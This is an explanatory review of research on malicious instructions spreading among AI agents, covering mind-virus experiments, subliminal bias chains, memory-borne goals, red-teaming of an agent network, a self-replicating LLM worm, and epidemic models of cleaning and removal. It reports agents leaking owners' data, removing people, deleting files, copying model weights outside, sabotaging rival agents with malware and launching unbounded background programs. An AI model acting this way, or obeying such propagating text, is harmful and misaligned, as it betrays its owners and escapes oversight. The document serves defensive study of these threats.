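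### Busy agents and wary ones

Agents with a blank soul file and nothing to do were the easiest to infect. Giving them a coding task lowered the infection rate, mostly because agents that were already infected woke up, found their project files, and were distracted from passing the message on. The task protects an infected agent's neighbours more than the agent itself, whose soul file still contains the message. A distinctive personality gave no reliable protection. An agent playing a pirate stayed in character while it installed the attacker's software and saved the message.

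Telling agents that they were meeting strangers on an agent network made them more suspicious and lowered infection considerably. The researchers also built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where an infected agent had to spread the message through posts. No message written for this setting reached a second hop, even when its content was harmless. Other posts competed for attention, and the infected agents' own posts were too diluted to infect anyone. They had some success only after they added ordinary malware, a script that overwrote the soul file directly. With the script, about 60% of attempts on Gemini 3 Flash completed one hop. The researchers also searched the real Moltbook and found no clear case of sustained spread from agent to agent.

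### A short warning, and some cures

The most effective defence was a paragraph added to the soul file. It warned that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on is the sign of one. It told the agent to refuse such requests and help stop the spread. With this warning, none of the four action messages spread.

The researchers then tried to defeat the warning. They ran 15 more generations of tuning on Haiku 4.5, with more than 150 messages, and none spread beyond one hop. The best message had about a 5% chance of infecting even the first agent. The warning is hard to evade because it describes the request to pass the message on, which this kind of mind virus can't spread without. If the message plays down that request, the next agent tends not to forward it.

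In many cases, the warned agent also cured the infected one by persuading it to rewrite its soul file. One cured agent replaced the message with a note that explained the trick, credited the agent that had spotted it, and advised against blindly following its own files. The cure and the infection both rely on the same weakness, which is that one agent's message can change another's instructions. The cure also requires the infected agent to be open to argument, and a malicious agent under an attacker's control might not be.

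The warning's effect in a working office is less clear. Warned agents in the chain met only infected partners, whereas office agents receive many legitimate requests to do something and tell a colleague. An agent that refused those requests would be safe but not very useful. The researchers acknowledge that a jailbreak that made the agent ignore its instructions might also get past the warning. Written security rules were much less effective against AgentWorm, although the models and routes were different.

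### A bias that no message mentions

Mind viruses spread through open argument, so someone reading the messages can see the influence. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of influence that is much harder to notice, called subliminal prompting, in which text with no apparent connection to a subject shifts a model's answers about it. For example, telling the small model Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. Nobody can fully explain such links, and they differ from model to model. The researchers found the links they used by trying every three-digit number from 000 to 999.

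The researchers gave the first of six agents a number and told it to share its fondness for that number. In the chain layout, each agent messaged only the next one. In the bidirectional layout, the conversation ran to the end of the chain and then back, with each agent replying to the one before it. The researchers ran 20 conversations for each number, and after each conversation they asked every agent for its favourite animal 200 times. They discarded conversations in which an agent had named the target animal, which made up under 1% of the total.

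The bias weakened along the chain but did not vanish. With the ten numbers most closely linked to lions, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as an unprompted model, and the sixth named it 3.1 times as often. The two layouts gave similar results.

Part of that increase is unrelated to the hidden link, because talking about any number changes the answers. To account for this, the researchers repeated the test with ten random numbers. Compared with those, the lion numbers raised the share of "lion" answers by an average of 20-fold at the first agent, 5-fold at the third and 2.1-fold at the sixth. The effect for lions was among the strongest. Across all ten animals, the average increase at the sixth agent ranged from zero to 2.1-fold, and the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for three animals. The paper's headline figure of about sevenfold at the last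 agent makes the attack look stronger because it compares the best of ten numbers with the average of ten random ones.

The effect was smaller in a test of truthfulness, which compared numbers that made Qwen more accurate on questions about common misconceptions with numbers that made it less accurate. The average gap in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point at the first of three agents and 0.4 points at the third. The conversation itself lowered accuracy far more, as the third agent scored about 74% with either kind of number, compared with 78.7% for the model on its own. The version of *Thought Virus* listed by the machine-learning conference ICML replaces "viral misalignment" in the title with "spreading subliminal biases", which fits these results better.

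### What this means for message filters

Message filters usually check for harmful requests or forbidden subjects, but the agents in the lion experiment were discussing a number. Paraphrasing each message before delivery, a common defence against attacks that depend on exact wording, may not help either, because early small-scale trials suggested that the effect survives it. Weckbecker and colleagues conclude that the attack evades both defences, but they infer this from how the attack works and did not test the messages on a real filter. A filter that checked for unusual fixations might well detect six office agents repeatedly praising 613.

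Running the agents on different models may be a better defence. The link between a number and an animal is specific to a particular model, so an agent on another model could pick up the preference for 613 without changing its view of lions. The administrator could also ask the agents the same questions every week, since a shift in their answers could reveal a bias that doesn't appear in any message.

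Open persuasion is easier for a filter to detect, though wording can mislead the filter. The mind viruses that Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved were full of references to resonance, nodes, consciousness and survival after a memory wipe. A filter could search for such language, but most of it came from how the models tend to write when asked for something that spreads. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of newly written messages and 99% of those that had survived selection. Harmful messages generally did worse when the researchers removed these themes, but some still spread well without them.

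### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either study on newer models. *Thought Virus* used only small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so its relevance to current agents is uncertain.

The closest evidence comes from *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. One agent received a harmful or unwanted goal that it couldn't carry out in its current session. A second agent, with normal instructions and an unrelated task, later loaded the first agent's memory. In 58% of runs, the first agent saved the goal and the second acted on it. The figure was 18% when the first agent's instructions described its values but didn't state the goal, and zero without either kind of instruction. As with mind viruses, clearly harmful goals spread less often than merely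 unwanted ones (48% against 68%).

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate here, at 85%, and Claude Opus 5 had the lowest, at 21%. Gemini had recognised and refused self-copying messages in the virus chain. Its rate may have been high here because the goal came from a note in its own memory and only had to spread a single hop, with no further copying.

A stronger model can also inherit a goal from a weaker one. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol copied a model's weights to an outside computer in one of eight runs when it had to write the note itself, and in five of eight when GPT-5 Mini had written it. Some goals remained effective after 100 unrelated sessions. In one failed case, the agent in the eleventh session added a warning that the note was malicious, and later agents stopped following it.

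*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that malicious text also spread among assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, another newer model. The text spread through shared documents, and an attacker's service restored it at each step. It reached 38% of assistants in the main test. Some agents kept the attacker's goal but reworded the instruction to pass it on, which is the opposite of the drift in the virus chain.

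Das and colleagues tested a filter in which Claude Opus 4.8 read every note before it entered memory and rejected those that looked hostile. This cut the overall success rate from 58% to 27%. The rate fell from 48% to 14% for clearly harmful goals, but only from 68% to 40% for unwanted ones, because the agents could write those up as ordinary policies or lessons learned. Removing the memory tool altogether lowered the rate further, but agents then left the goal in ordinary files, and 11% of runs still succeeded.

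## What has been seen in live networks and realistic tests

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose which agents would meet and gave them little else to do. Agents on a working platform have weeks of history, tasks to do for their owners and many other messages to read. The evidence from working platforms is patchy, and much of it describes single incidents with no success rate, but it is closer to what an administrator would face.

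### One message through six agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks by the company's researchers on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been active for weeks. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. The agents could post in a forum, message each other, schedule meetings, trade goods and send money. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several GPT-5 models.

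The attacker tested spread by sending one agent a single message, presented as a game. The message asked for private data from the owner's wallet and told the agent to pass the request to another agent in the platform's directory. All six agents in the test group complied, and each chose the next target itself. The message returned to the first agent after six hops and went on circulating for more than twelve minutes. It triggered over 100 calls to language models, all billed to the agents' owners.

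In this test, agents infected other agents and private data leaked, though only to the testers. The test doesn't show how far the message would have spread among the rest of the 100 agents. Nobody noticed and removed it. It stopped when the agents reached the platform's action limits, which would have paused any busy agent, infected or not. It's unclear whether the message would have started spreading again once the limits reset.

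The infected agents also found their targets in the platform's directory. A registry that helps an administrator keep track of agents is just as useful for spreading malicious messages among them.

### Many attempts on Moltbook, little spread

Moltbook, the public social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch, according to Shapira and colleagues. It would be a good place to find self-copying messages if they spread easily on live networks. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million Moltbook posts, collected up to 18 March 2026. They first removed posts about a token that spammers were promoting, which halved the total. A keyword search cut the rest to about 35,000, and a language model then identified some 2,000 posts in which about 400 authors tried to spread something like a mind virus. The researchers then looked for other posts that shared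 links, phrases or general content with these.

The most prominent attempt was an invitation for agents to post in one section of the site, attach its full text to all their future posts, and save that rule in memory. Seven accounts, posting at matching intervals and probably run by one person, produced the great majority of the posts. A few other agents followed the instruction, so the invitation spread one hop. But they stopped soon after the seven accounts did, whereas an invitation that kept passing from agent to agent would have continued without those accounts.

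"Crustafarianism", a religion for agents, was a partial exception. One agent wrote most of the posts, but others kept posting for a short while after it slowed down. The religion came with an installation command that overwrote an agent's soul file, so it could have spread like ordinary malware. But other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts containing that command, and some of the interest may have come from human owners who had read about the religion elsewhere.

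The researchers call this a rough analysis. A keyword search finds open requests to pass something on, but it would miss the kind of hidden bias that *Thought Virus* tested, an agent that saved a message and never posted about it, and anything that spread among the discarded spam. Still, the result is consistent with the team's failure to get a message past one hop on a private copy of the site.

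Several differences may explain why a message spread so easily at Microsoft and so poorly on Moltbook. The models differed, and the level of trust probably did too, since agents on a company platform have more reason to cooperate than strangers on a public site. The Microsoft message also went directly to one agent at a time, while a Moltbook post competes with everything else on the page. Papadopoulos and colleagues add that an attacker gains little from self-copying on a site where any post can reach any agent. Flooding the site with posts, as the seven accounts did, is easier. A self-copying message is more useful in an office where only the mail agent can reach the invoice agent.

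### A compromised agent that tried to remove others

*Agents of Chaos* followed a handful of OpenClaw agents. In its most relevant case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash proposed that they write a "constitution" together for running the group's chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. Because the researcher could still edit the document, they could later change Ash's behaviour without touching any of its files.

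Ash at first refused about half of the harmful instructions that the researcher added. The researcher reworded them, sometimes using the refusal as a guide, and eventually Ash complied every time. It removed people from the server, including members of the research team, and sent another agent, Flux, manipulative emails intended to make it shut down. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link and explained the rules without being told to. This exposed them to the rules but stopped short of infecting them.

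To repair Ash, its owner would have to delete the link from Ash's memory and undo whatever Ash had done. A scan of Ash's files for harmful instructions might find nothing, because the instructions were on somebody else's web page.

Another researcher tried a blunter approach, asking an agent to publish a fake system notice on Moltbook. Hidden instructions in the notice would have made its readers send identifying data to an outside address and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the hidden instructions, recognised their purpose, and refused. It also refused when the researcher put the instructions in an image.

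Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and their cases can't be used to estimate how often they do. The agents could run any command and talked to many people, although OpenClaw's security advice is to keep untrusted people away from an agent's channels. A more cautious owner would have prevented some of the failures.

### False claims and borrowed trust

An attacker can also use healthy agents without giving them anything to copy. In a second Microsoft test, the attacker persuaded one agent to post a false warning that another was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few more to vote for the post and comment on it. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that started it. Some agents invented supporting evidence. Another agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

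The attacker never posted anything. Most of the agents that joined in had no instruction to join, so a search of their files for copied text would miss them. The platform restricts some tools for agents with low scores, so a campaign like this could make a healthy agent lose access to those tools.

Shapira and colleagues saw a false claim spread outside the network. A researcher posing as the owner of an agent called Ash told it that a named person was planning violence and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its entire contact list, and within minutes recipients were asking what was going on. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, but the site had temporarily suspended it for an unrelated reason, which blocked the post but not the emails.

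Checking a claim with other agents helps only if those agents are independent. Microsoft Research had an attacker register three agents with official-sounding names through the platform's ordinary sign-up. All three contacted each target agent about an invented audit, and each named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. Many targets complied. One handed over a list of five agents it had been messaging, with a summary of each conversation. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, which is a lasting compromise. Others refused, and one said that "a chorus is not a credential". The three agents were properly registered, but registration doesn't show whether agents belong to the same person.

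The fourth Microsoft test shows how quickly the source of an attack can be hidden. The attacker told a go-between agent to act as a welcoming "buddy" to a second agent and report back on its setup. The go-between wrote its own questionnaire, which didn't mention the attacker. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its owner's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation, and the go-between passed it all on. If the victim's owner had investigated, they would have found only the go-between, which was following what looked like a normal request. An operator with records of every message could trace the whole chain, but neither agent could see all of it.

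An impostor can also destroy an agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher pretended to be the owner of the agent Ash, which recognised the deception and refused to cooperate. The researcher tried again in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion. This time Ash deleted all its persistent files and gave the researcher administrative access. Ash had no reliable way to tell the impostor from its owner, so the impostor could use the owner's powers.

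### Agents that warned the others

A few agents on Microsoft's platform slowed the attacks. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although it was instructed only to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

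Microsoft Research gives no before-and-after success rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. The warnings spread through the same forum as the smear and stayed there, so new agents could read them before being attacked. Doug's warning to Mira in *Agents of Chaos* may have been less durable. The researchers found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so a later session might well begin without it.

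Microsoft Research recommends limits on how many hops a message can make and how fast agents can send, quarantine for suspected cases of spread, and logs of what each agent sent to which others. It did not test these measures together. The limit on actions was the only platform control that visibly ended an attack, and it did so after the message had passed through all six agents.

### A worm that brings its own model

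*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory worm in which every copy is a malicious agent. The worm breaks into a computer, then installs and starts a copy of itself, which looks for more computers. Unlike all the attacks above, it does not depend on getting an existing agent to accept some text.

An ordinary computer worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop it by patching the flaws it uses. This worm runs an open-weight language model, which anybody can download, and writes an attack to suit each machine. If the machine has a powerful enough graphics processor (GPU), the worm sets up its own copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on machines without such a GPU send their prompts to an infected machine that has one.

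The team released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it correctly identified a weakness on 31.3 machines, gained administrator access to 23.1 and installed a working copy on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. Only 44% of individual break-in attempts succeeded. Most failures occurred because the model wrote faulty attack code, but other copies kept retrying the machines where earlier attempts had failed. The worm also read published advisories to exploit flaws that became public after the model's training had ended, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with such flaws.

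Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no central point that a defender could switch off. No AI company serves the model, so there is no account to close, and no registry lists the copies. If a defender shuts down one machine with a GPU, the copies that relied on it use another instead. Surviving copies can also reinfect cleaned machines.

That argument rests more on the design than on the main experiment. To save hardware, the 15 runs all used a shared pool of GPUs, a central component that the worm is meant to do without. The researchers tested separately whether the worm could set up its own model on a captured machine, and it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts. Copies on small machines still can't do anything without a model to query. The test network had five machines designated as having GPUs. To stop the remaining copies, a defender would have to find and disconnect every infected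 machine of that kind, and even that would fail if the attacker kept a model running elsewhere.

The network was also an easy target. Every machine had at least one deliberate weakness and could connect to every other machine, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm did not conceal its activity. It still took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists measures that would interrupt its spread: dividing the network into segments, isolating infected machines, patching, and revoking credentials. Revocation matters because the copies share any passwords they find.

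The worm did not escape the laboratory. The researchers placed their controls outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them. This was a sensible precaution because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt.

Later worms may not need expensive hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models on cheap connected devices such as television boxes. One model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models could do many of the steps of replication separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A worm that runs on such devices might take days to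 double in number, but defenders would have to find it on far more machines.

### Trouble without an attacker

Agents can also disrupt each other without being told to. In one *Agents of Chaos* incident, two agents kept replying to each other until their owner panicked and took one down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages, so it was not an endless loop. The researchers then deliberately set up a loop by telling two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's posts. The exchange lasted about an hour and ended when the agents stopped their own scheduled jobs. In a related test, Ash answered a simple request to monitor a file by starting two background programs with no stopping condition. Neither agent was infected, but the programs would have kept running after the conversation ended.

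Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which Claude agents became hostile to one another. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) explains that three groups of agents shared a virtual machine, and each had orders to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. According to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), the agents did not know at first that they had rivals. Within four hours of noticing one another, they concluded that the interference was deliberate and began to fight. They killed each other's processes, and one later admitted that it had "behaved badly" with a hidden background program. Ticong's *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (2026) reports that the sabotage escalated to self-replicating malware.

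These agents came into conflict because their orders were incompatible. No outsider had attacked them, and the conflict could begin without one agent infecting another. The usual remedies are therefore poorly suited to this case. Restoring an agent to its original state would give it the same task again, and it would probably run into the same rivals. Removing one group would leave two others with incompatible orders. The fix is to change the assignments, or at least to tell the agents about each other.

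One incident in 2026 reached an outside company. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts a talk in which OpenAI researchers described how their agents had coordinated during a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used channels nobody had intended for coordination, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. This is a case of agents influencing each other in a real attack, although following an example is a weaker form of influence than adopting an instruction and passing it on.

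In another case that year, agents posted notes on a public German wiki and moved them as pages were deleted. Deleting a page was therefore not enough to remove the agents' notes, though moving a note doesn't infect other agents.

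## When removal outpaces spread

To contain an infection, an administrator has to clean or remove infected agents faster than they infect others, the same problem faced by whoever was deleting notes from the German wiki. Two standard models from epidemiology describe how spread and removal interact. In the SIS model, a cleaned agent returns to work and can be infected again, while in the SIR model, a removed agent never returns.

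### Two models of an outbreak

*Epidemics models in Networks* (Pereira, 2025) derives both models from a few assumptions, including that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. $S$ is the share of agents that are healthy but susceptible, and $I$ is the share that are infected. While nearly all agents are healthy, an infected agent infects $\beta$ others per unit of time. Later, some of the agents it meets are already infected, so new infections appear at the rate $\beta S I$. Operators deal with infected agents at the rate $\gamma I$.

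In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), every agent is in one of two states, so $S = 1 - I$ and

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta I(1-I) - \gamma I .$$

At the start $I$ is tiny and $1-I$ is close to 1, so the right-hand side is roughly $(\beta-\gamma)I$. The infection grows exponentially if $\beta > \gamma$ and shrinks if $\beta < \gamma$. An agent stays infected for $1/\gamma$ on average, so during that time it infects

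$$r_0 = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}$$

others. This is the reproduction number, and the infection grows only if it is above 1. In other words, each infected agent has to more than replace itself before somebody cleans it.

Growth slows as healthy agents become scarce. Setting the growth rate to zero gives the share of agents infected once the infection settles, $I^* = 1 - 1/r_0$. With a reproduction number $r_0$ of 2, that share is half. Individual agents keep catching the infection and losing it, but the number infected stays the same.

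The SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed) adds a share $R$ of agents that are out of the network permanently:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I .$$

The threshold is the same, because at the start hardly anyone is in the removed group. But $S$ can only fall. Once it drops below $1/r_0$, each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak eventually ends. Dividing the first equation by the third gives $dS/dR = -r_0 S$, so $S = e^{-r_0 R}$. At the end nobody is infected and $S = 1 - R$, which means that the final removed share $z$ satisfies

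$$z = 1 - e^{-r_0 z}.$$

Pereira applies this relation to flu in an English boarding school in 1978. Of 763 boys, 19 escaped infection, which gives a reproduction number of about 3.8.

### An image that spread among simulated agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) applied the SIS model to AI agents two years before AgentWorm. The agents ran mainly on LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that reads images and text, and each kept an album of recent images. The researchers made small changes to one image until agents that held it tended to pick it out of the album, show it to their partners and produce a harmful sentence the researchers had chosen.

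In each round the agents paired off at random. One agent in each pair asked about an image from its album, and the other answered and saved that image, so the infection could pass in only one direction. Let $\beta$ be the chance that an infected questioner infects a healthy partner, and $\gamma$ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The infected share $c$ then follows

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c .$$

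The infection dies out if $\beta \le 2\gamma$. Otherwise, the infected share of agents settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. The factor of 2 appears because an agent asks the questions in only half the rounds. Agents recovered without an administrator because newer images eventually pushed the harmful one out of the album.

When growth is exponential, population size has little effect on how long the spread takes. If every attempt succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. In the largest simulation, the image reached nearly all of a million agents within 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues describe this run as starting from one agent, but to save computation they had put the image into 1,024 albums. By their formula, a single starting agent would have needed roughly 14 more rounds. In a population of 256, they did start from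 a single agent, and 90% of the agents had produced the harmful sentence at least once within about 17 rounds.

Faster recovery slowed the infection without stopping it. Cutting the album from ten images to two lowered the infected share after 16 rounds from 78% to 54% for one version of the malicious image, but the share still reached 90% by about round 23. Mixing two models didn't help, but the researchers had tuned the image on both, and an attacker who knew only one might have done worse. Ordinary text injections infected no agents in these simulations, so the study is better evidence for how such an infection grows than for how easily one starts.

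### AgentWorm among 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues put their measured success rates into an SIS model of 40,000 OpenClaw agents. In each cycle, an infected agent contacts $k = 5$ others and infects each with probability $a$, which ranges from 0.84 for Minimax-M2.5 to 0.40 for Kimi-K2.5. Operators clean a share $g$ of the infected agents per cycle. Early in the outbreak, one infected agent becomes $1 + ka$ infected agents by the end of a cycle if nobody cleans any. To use the smooth equation above, the researchers converted both quantities into continuous rates:

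$$\beta = \ln(1 + ka), \qquad \gamma = -\ln(1 - g).$$

For Minimax, $1 + 5 \times 0.84 = 5.2$, so the spread rate is $\beta \approx 1.65$. If operators clean half the infected agents each cycle, the removal rate is $\gamma \approx 0.69$, the reproduction number is about 2.4, and infection settles at 58% of agents. For Kimi, the same calculation gives a reproduction number of about 1.6, and infection settles at 37%. If operators clean only 5% per cycle, infection settles between 95% and 97% for every model, and with Minimax it comes close to its final level in seven or eight cycles.

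The paper also labels the product $ka$, which is 4.2 for Minimax, as $R_0$. This product is the number of infections each infected agent causes in a single cycle. It leaves out cleaning, so it can make an infection look more or less likely to persist than it is. With one contact per cycle and the average success rate of 63%, each infected agent infects only 0.63 others per cycle. The infection still persists if operators clean 5% of agents per cycle, because an infected agent has about twenty cycles to find victims, but it dies out if they clean half.

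### How much cleaning is enough

The infection shrinks when $\gamma$ exceeds $\beta$. With the rates above, that means

$$(1 + ka)(1 - g) < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad g > \frac{ka}{1 + ka}.$$

One infected Minimax agent becomes 5.2 in a cycle, so for the infection to shrink, operators have to clean more than 4.2 of every 5.2, or about 81%. One infected Kimi agent becomes three, so they have to clean more than two of every three, or about 67%.

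| | Minimax-M2.5 | Average of five models | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per contact | 84% | 63% | 40% |
| Infected in the long run, 5% cleaned per cycle | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Infected in the long run, 50% cleaned per cycle | 58% | 51% | 37% |
| Share to clean per cycle to end the outbreak | 81% | 76% | 67% |
| Peak infected, 50% permanently removed per cycle | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| Removed by the end, 50% permanently removed per cycle | 88% | 81% | 63% |

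In Zhang and colleagues' equations, cleaning ends the outbreak above the shares in the table. The equations therefore don't support their broad conclusion, drawn from the 50% case, that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent compromise across the ecosystem. For Minimax, however, the average infected agent would have to be clean again within about 0.6 of a cycle. It is doubtful that thousands of separate owners could keep up that pace, though one administrator with six agents might.

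Anything that makes infection harder also lowers the share that operators have to clean. With two contacts per cycle instead of five, the required share for Minimax falls from 81% to 63%. The strictest written security rule from the AgentWorm tests looked weak on its own, but with five contacts it would lower the required share from 76% to 65% on the four models tested.

### Removing agents for good

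If the operators still catch half the infected agents each cycle but remove them permanently, the reproduction number stays at 2.4 for Minimax and 1.6 for Kimi, so the infection still grows at first. This time it ends, but only after infecting seven in eight of the Minimax agents and 63% of the Kimi agents, all of which the operators remove. Of 40,000 Minimax agents, about 5,000 would be left.

Fewer agents are infected at any one time than under cleaning, with a peak of 22% for Minimax. But the outbreak ends mainly because few healthy agents are left to infect, so permanent removal at this pace is a poor choice for anyone who needs the agents to work. If the operators removed more than 81% of infected agents per cycle from the start, the infection would shrink at once and they would lose very few agents.

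The result also depends on removed agents staying away. If a registry lets an owner register a replacement at no cost, with the same settings and the same weakness, the replacement is healthy but can be infected, like a cleaned agent in the SIS model. If owners register replacements immediately, SIR turns back into SIS, and 58% of the Minimax agents are infected in the long run.

Slower re-registration gives something in between. Let owners of removed agents return at the rate $\rho$. When the numbers settle, removals balance returns, so $\gamma I = \rho R$, while the healthy share is $1/r_0$ as before. The three shares add up to 1, which gives

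$$I^* = \frac{1 - 1/r_0}{1 + \gamma/\rho}.$$

If an owner takes as long to return as an agent typically stays infected, $\rho = \gamma$ and the Minimax level halves to 29%. A longer waiting period lowers it further. But in a large population, any steady return of vulnerable agents keeps the infection going.

Even this assumes that replacement agents are uninfected. If an owner restores an agent from a backup that contains the malicious text, the agent returns infected, so removing it only stopped it temporarily. The same is true when the operator of a malicious agent registers it again under a new name. Ideally, an agent returns protected, for example with OpenClaw's sandbox switched on. It then belongs in the model's removed group, like an immune person in a human epidemic, even though it is running again.

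### Fixed links between agents

In the models so far any agent could meet any other, whereas office agents usually have fixed links. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if agents $i$ and $j$ share a link and 0 otherwise, and let $\beta$ now be the rate of infection over one link. The chance $I_i$ that agent $i$ is infected follows

$$\frac{dI_i}{dt} = \beta(1 - I_i)\sum_j A_{ij} I_j - \gamma I_i .$$

Pereira shows that a small infection dies out when

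$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,\lambda_1 < 1,$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links $A$, known as the adjacency matrix. The eigenvalue measures how fast the number of possible routes through the network multiplies with each extra hop. If every agent has $k$ links, there are $k$ choices at each hop and $\lambda_1 = k$. In a star, where $m$ outer agents link only to a hub, a route has $m$ choices when it leaves the hub and one choice, back to the hub, when it leaves an outer agent. It multiplies by $m$ every two hops, so $\lambda_1 = \sqrt{m}$.

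Suppose the other five office agents talk only to the mail agent. The eigenvalue is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, and it drops to zero if the administrator removes the mail agent, because no links remain. If all six agents talk to each other, the eigenvalue is 5, and removing any one of them lowers it only to 4. With $\beta/\gamma = 0.3$, multiplying this ratio by the eigenvalue gives 0.67 for the first network, which is below the threshold of 1 even before any removal. The fully connected network starts at 1.5. Removing one agent lowers it to 1.2, and removing a second lowers it to 0.9, below the threshold.

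A star with 100 outer agents and the same rates is much more dangerous. Its value is 3, though removing the hub still brings it to zero. Removing an agent never raises the eigenvalue, so in this model no removal makes the spread worse, though some achieve almost nothing. After the hub is removed, any infected outer agents stay infected until somebody cleans them.

### Which agent to remove first

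AgentWorm's projection gives every agent the same five contacts. If contacts are uneven, the average can greatly understate how easily an infection spreads. Pereira shows that in many random networks the eigenvalue is close to the average squared number of contacts divided by the average number. Suppose nine agents in ten have two contacts each, and the tenth has 32. The average is still five, but the eigenvalue is about 21, because the busiest agents are both easier to infect and better at infecting others.

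The administrator can also use this. In that network, about 64% of an ordinary agent's links lead to busy agents, so removing the busy tenth leaves the others with 0.7 links each on average. That is too few to connect them in one large network, and the infection can then spread only within small, separate groups.

Nodes can also be chosen for removal by measures other than their number of links. In *A Network Science Perspective on Evaluating Deep Graph Generative Models*, Mao, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of ranking nodes for removal. They removed the top 5% to 15% of nodes from parts of real email, friendship, trust and co-authorship networks, then simulated outbreaks with an SIR model. The three best rankings were betweenness, which counts the shortest paths that run through a node; PageRank, which measures how often a random walk visits a node; and leverage, which compares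 a node's links with those of its neighbours. The worst ranking picked nodes from the most tightly connected core, perhaps because the rest of the core can still spread the infection. The better rankings also tended to reduce the network's largest eigenvalue more.

An agent that connects two departments may therefore be a better first choice than one with more links inside a single department. However, Mao and colleagues used networks of people, and the simulations assumed a full map of the links and enough time to act on it.

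Cleaning a hub but leaving it connected may not help for long, because the neighbours it infected can infect it again. *Intermittent quarantine suppresses epidemic spreading beyond simple contact reduction* (Moraes and Ferreira, 2026) simulates two ways to interrupt this cycle. Switching individual links off half the time had about the same effect as permanently removing half the links. When whole nodes were switched off half the time, an SIS infection needed a transmission rate up to 60% higher to persist than it did with half the nodes permanently removed.

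The difference arises because a node that loses only some of its links can still infect others over the rest, whereas a node that loses all of them may recover before it reconnects. This favours suspending an infected agent completely over blocking some of its channels, but only if somebody cleans it during the suspension. The simulated nodes recovered by themselves, but an agent with a malicious persistent file would come back as infectious as before.

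### Layouts tested with language models

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five layouts with real model output in *NetSafe*. Each layout had six GPT-4o-mini agents, one of which argued for wrong answers. The others shared their answers and reasons with their neighbours over ten rounds. The table gives the honest agents' average accuracy on 153 true-or-false statements and each layout's largest eigenvalue.

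| Layout | Largest eigenvalue | Accuracy in round 1 | Round 10, one attacker | Round 10, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.8 | 93.5% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| Tree | 1.9 | 93.9% | 75.0% | 63.4% |
| Ring | 2.0 | 93.9% | 78.2% | 71.7% |
| Star | 3.4 | 95.0% | 66.8% | 57.0% |
| Fully connected | 5.0 | 94.1% | 80.4% | 58.5% |

The star's eigenvalue is above $\sqrt{5}$ because the distances that Yu and colleagues report fit a network whose outer agents are connected in a ring as well as to the hub. A pure star might have behaved differently.

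With one attacker, the fully connected group came second best overall and best of the five on maths problems, although its eigenvalue predicted that it would do worst. This is probably because each honest agent in the group heard from four honest colleagues and only one attacker. Honest colleagues can talk an agent out of a factual mistake, whereas healthy neighbours in an epidemic model offer no protection. With a second attacker, the group's accuracy fell almost to that of the star. The study's conclusion that more connected layouts are more vulnerable fits the star but not the fully connected group with one attacker.

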